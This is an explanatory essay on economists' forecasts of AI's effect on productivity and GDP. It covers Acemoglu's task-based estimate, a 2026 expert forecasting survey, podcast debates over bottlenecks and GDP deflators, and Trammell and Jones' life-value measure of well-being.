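The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly those tasks' share of output times their average cost saving. If tasks worth 10% of output became 20% cheaper, TFP would rise by about 2%.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, filled in the numbers for the United States:

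| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% |
| Share of work affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% |
| Labor's share of total costs | 53.5% |
| Average saving in total costs (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The first draft, which Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* quoted in April 2024, put the figure slightly higher, at 0.71%. GDP would rise a little more than TFP, by about 1% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

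The inputs are rough. The 20% comes from a study in which GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 work tasks, and Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could affect more than half of their activities. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu applied that figure to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and he admits that this is "not an innocuous step." The 27% is the average of two experiments, in which ChatGPT sped up writing by 40% and another AI tool sped up customer service by 14%.

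The result isn't very sensitive to the size of the savings. The ten-year gain rose only to 0.89% when Acemoglu added an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster, and it fell to 0.53% when he assumed that AI would save much less on tasks that are hard to learn.

The share of tasks matters much more. If AI could profitably do all of the exposed 20%, the same formula would give a gain of 2.9%. If it also eliminated all labor costs in those tasks, the gain would be about 11%, or roughly one percentage point a year. So this calculation can't produce explosive growth unless AI can do far more than a fifth of the work, which Epoch AI assumes it eventually will.

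Acemoglu's figures are probably too low now, since the experiments tested tools that are several generations old. In Fortune (2024), he acknowledged that AI might soon be able to do much more than 4.6% of tasks, or might transform science, but he didn't think either was likely. He left scientific breakthroughs out of the estimate because he didn't expect large ones within ten years. He also left out improvements to tasks that machines already do, like the better-controlled warehouse heating in Fradkin's example.

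Fradkin's argument about whole processes gives another reason the estimate could be low. Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, so automating the first step of a process counts for as much as automating the last. If firms gain most when AI can do every step, experiments on people using AI for part of their work will understate the later gains.

Other estimates are much higher. The Conversable Economist (2025) reports that OECD economists expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade, roughly five to ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth. He also cites a baseline scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP doubles in ten years, which requires growth of about 7% a year.

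### Steering AI toward workers

Acemoglu's paper comes up regularly on *Justified Posteriors*. Benzell has called it a favorite of the podcast, and Fradkin mentioned the episode about it in his note to Marginal Revolution. In September 2026 Benzell and Fradkin released an interview with Acemoglu about "pro-worker AI."

Acemoglu thinks that larger productivity gains will probably depend on AI creating new tasks for workers, and that researchers are not focusing on this. Erik Brynjolfsson expects much larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does, but Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he was pleased Brynjolfsson increasingly wanted to redirect AI toward complementing people.

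Fradkin is skeptical of that remedy. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*, he said calls for such a push had "a whiff of central planning." He thought it was very hard to predict which technologies would replace workers and which would help them, and ridiculous to expect a government to tax them accordingly. Goldfarb suggested a government could tax capital more heavily relative to labor without picking technologies. Fradkin found this the most plausible version but still very blunt, since a lot of capital has nothing to do with automation.

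This disagreement is about policy, because a person could think Acemoglu's estimate was right and still doubt that governments could get a better outcome by steering research.

### The 2026 survey

Acemoglu is not a typical forecaster. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about AI progress by 2030 and economic growth by mid-century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, reports that respondents included 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The paper's co-authors include Kevin Bryan and Basil Halperin, whom Fradkin and Benzell have interviewed.

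The survey described three scenarios for 2030. Fradkin summarized them for Goldfarb and gave the economists' average probabilities:

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Help with research like a PhD student, finish half of eight-hour coding tasks, and guide robots around a home with some help | 39% |
| Moderate | Run partly autonomous labs, finish five-day coding tasks, and control robots that do basic jobs | 47% |
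| Rapid | Outperform the best people in research, coding and leadership, and do nearly all physical tasks | 14% |

Goldfarb, who had deliberately not read the survey, gave roughly even odds to moderate and rapid progress, then said he should have left 5% or 10% for slow progress. He thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in some respects, which suggests that the 39% economists gave that scenario was too high.

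Yet his growth forecast was almost the same as theirs. He expected GDP to grow by 2% to 3% a year in 2050, and the economists' median was 2.5%. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median was also 2.5% among AI company employees, policy researchers, the highly accurate forecasters and the public. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

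So economists are not the only people who make the modest forecast, and it doesn't depend on expecting slow AI progress. The forecast of half a percentage point of extra growth a year is also about five times what Acemoglu's estimate implies for GDP, though the two forecasts cover different periods.

Fradkin first described that half point as all the growth that would come from AI. Goldfarb objected that the usual 2% also comes from innovation, and that without AI, growth might have fallen to zero. Fradkin agreed completely. Growth of 2.5% could therefore include a large contribution from AI if other sources of growth were shrinking.

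He then asked what Goldfarb would forecast if he knew that AI progress would be rapid. Benzell said it was hard to get above 3%, and Goldfarb agreed, because the economy has many bottlenecks. Fradkin said this again put Goldfarb close to the median economist. Goldfarb answered "we'll find out" when asked to name the biggest bottleneck.

That answer is weaker for 2050 than it would be for 2027. In the survey's rapid scenario, the economy would have two decades, rather than GATE's two years, to build housing and reorganize firms after robots became able to do nearly all physical work. A bottleneck would have to be nearly permanent to hold growth at 3% for that long.

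Economists also have a mixed record of predicting how quickly the effects of AI will arrive. Goldfarb said that his 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, written with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, did not anticipate how soon AI would handle language and code, and that self-driving cars took longer than he expected. In the interview with Bryan, Fradkin similarly called earlier books about AI "a little too pessimistic about the technology" but a little too optimistic about how fast society would adopt it.

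### Why cheap goods shrink

Fradkin put the survey critics' main objection to Goldfarb, asking how growth could stay so low if robots can do nearly all work in homes and factories faster than people. He acknowledged that manufacturing and other physical work were already a fairly small part of GDP.

Goldfarb answered that if robots were that cheap and efficient, physical work would shrink to almost nothing as a share of GDP. Farming had become far more productive without raising GDP nearly as much. When Fradkin brought up robot doctors, Goldfarb said medicine would also become cheap and make up a smaller share of GDP.

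His argument depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Statisticians calculate the growth of real output by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending, and they update the weights as spending changes. They convert spending into real output using a price index called a deflator.

Suppose that an industry accounts for 10% of spending and its price gradually falls tenfold, because it needs only a tenth as many workers for each unit it sells. Nothing else changes in the economy except where people work:

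| What happens | Industry's share of spending afterwards | Total rise in real output |
|---|---|---|
| People spend as much as before, so they buy ten times as much | 10% | 26% |
| People buy only 20% more, and the displaced workers stay idle | 1% | 1% |
| People buy only 20% more, and the displaced workers move to other industries | 1% | 10% |

Food is like the second and third cases, because people can eat only so much. Goldfarb's analogy explains why an industry's contribution to growth can shrink as it becomes more productive. But displaced farm workers went on to produce other things, so the third case is closer to what happened.

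Even the most favorable case, a rise of 26% over 20 years, adds just over one percentage point a year, which is far from explosive growth. If every industry became ten times as productive over those 20 years, output would grow by about 12% a year. Robots and AI would have to keep making huge improvements to nearly everything to sustain growth of 20% or more a year.

A forecast of 3% still looks low for a world in which robots can do nearly all physical work. Those robots would free far more than a tenth of the workforce, and the survey's rapid-progress scenario also includes AI that outperforms the best human researchers. Goldfarb's analogy shows why growth might be much slower than one would expect from the technology, but it doesn't show that growth must stay near 3%.

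### What a cure for cancer would add

Fradkin then asked about a cancer cure that robots could provide very efficiently. He thought people would value it so highly that properly deflating the cost of existing cancer treatment would show a very large effect on GDP. He granted that statisticians might not calculate this effect correctly.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose cancer care makes up 1% of output and treatment gives the average patient one more healthy year. If a cure then gives 20 healthy years at a tenth of the cost, the price of a healthy year falls 200-fold.

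Total output rises by 19% if statisticians value the extra years at the old price, but by only 0.1% if they use the new price. US statisticians average the results of the two methods, which would give about 9% if the change happened all at once. But if they counted courses of treatment instead of healthy years, they would record a big fall in price and no increase in output.

Fradkin is therefore right that a good deflator could show a large gain. Goldfarb had reason to doubt that the gain would appear in practice. He said economists had never properly deflated antibiotics or flush toilets. Even a 9% gain would happen only once, and spread over 20 years it would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

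Most of the benefit would be consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. A patient who would pay $300,000 for a cure and gets it for $1,000 has a surplus of $299,000, while GDP in current prices counts only the $1,000. Goldfarb agreed that a cure could hugely increase consumer surplus. He thought the increase would be much larger than the gains from digital technology, which economists still debate.

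He also thought a cure might become so cheap that people stopped thinking about it, as many do with food. Benzell replied that people would want more years of life in a way they don't want more calories. Goldfarb answered, "Potentially." If Benzell is right, medicine could keep a large share of spending even as treatments became much cheaper, and would add more to measured growth.

### Whether GDP is the thing to forecast

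Fradkin concluded that GDP would no longer be enough to judge how good the world of 2050 was. He asked why people were so interested in forecasting GDP if it was going to become "pretty uncoupled" from consumer surplus. He gave no growth forecast of his own.

Goldfarb was not sure the gap would be wider than in the past. He said GDP measures a country's economic capacity, which Benzell noted is useful to know for wars and public finance. GDP is also highly correlated with many measures of welfare. Goldfarb said any replacement would embed other values, whereas economists at least know which values GDP embeds.

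Fradkin doubted that they did. Deflators had come up in many of his conversations with economists, and he said most of them, himself included, hadn't thought much about what goes into one. Goldfarb pointed out that productivity researchers had worked on the problem for years, but admitted that there weren't many papers about it anymore.

GDP can also overstate how much better off people are. Benzell reminded Goldfarb that Acemoglu's paper allows for new tasks that do harm, such as manipulating people on social media or attacking computer systems. In one very speculative calculation, Acemoglu finds that AI could raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. Goldfarb was willing to measure what people would pay for a product, but not to judge whether they should want it.

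In August 2026, Fradkin and Benzell devoted an episode to *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), which tries to measure living standards without relying on GDP. The paper starts from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If a typical person would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million.

People give up more money for safety when their lives are better, but also when they are richer and an extra dollar means less to them. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones use interest rates and the rate at which people discount the future. In the simplest version, the growth in how good people's lives are equals

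growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of discounting − interest rate

This method can capture benefits that a price index misses. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, a very rich banker who died of an infection in 1836. He could not have bought antibiotics at any price, though they later became cheap.

They estimate that Americans' lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional consumption-based calculations suggest it roughly doubled. However, if the right interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they use, their method would show that well-being has fallen by more than half.

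The formula's result depends heavily on the interest rate. Suppose that the value of a statistical life grows by 3% a year, people discount the future by 1% a year and the interest rate is 2%. Well-being then grows by 2% a year and rises about fivefold in 80 years. If the interest rate is 6% instead, well-being shrinks by 2% a year and ends at about a fifth of its starting level. Trammell and Jones give Fradkin good reason to doubt that GDP captures the value of new goods, but their measure is too sensitive to replace GDP in forecasts.
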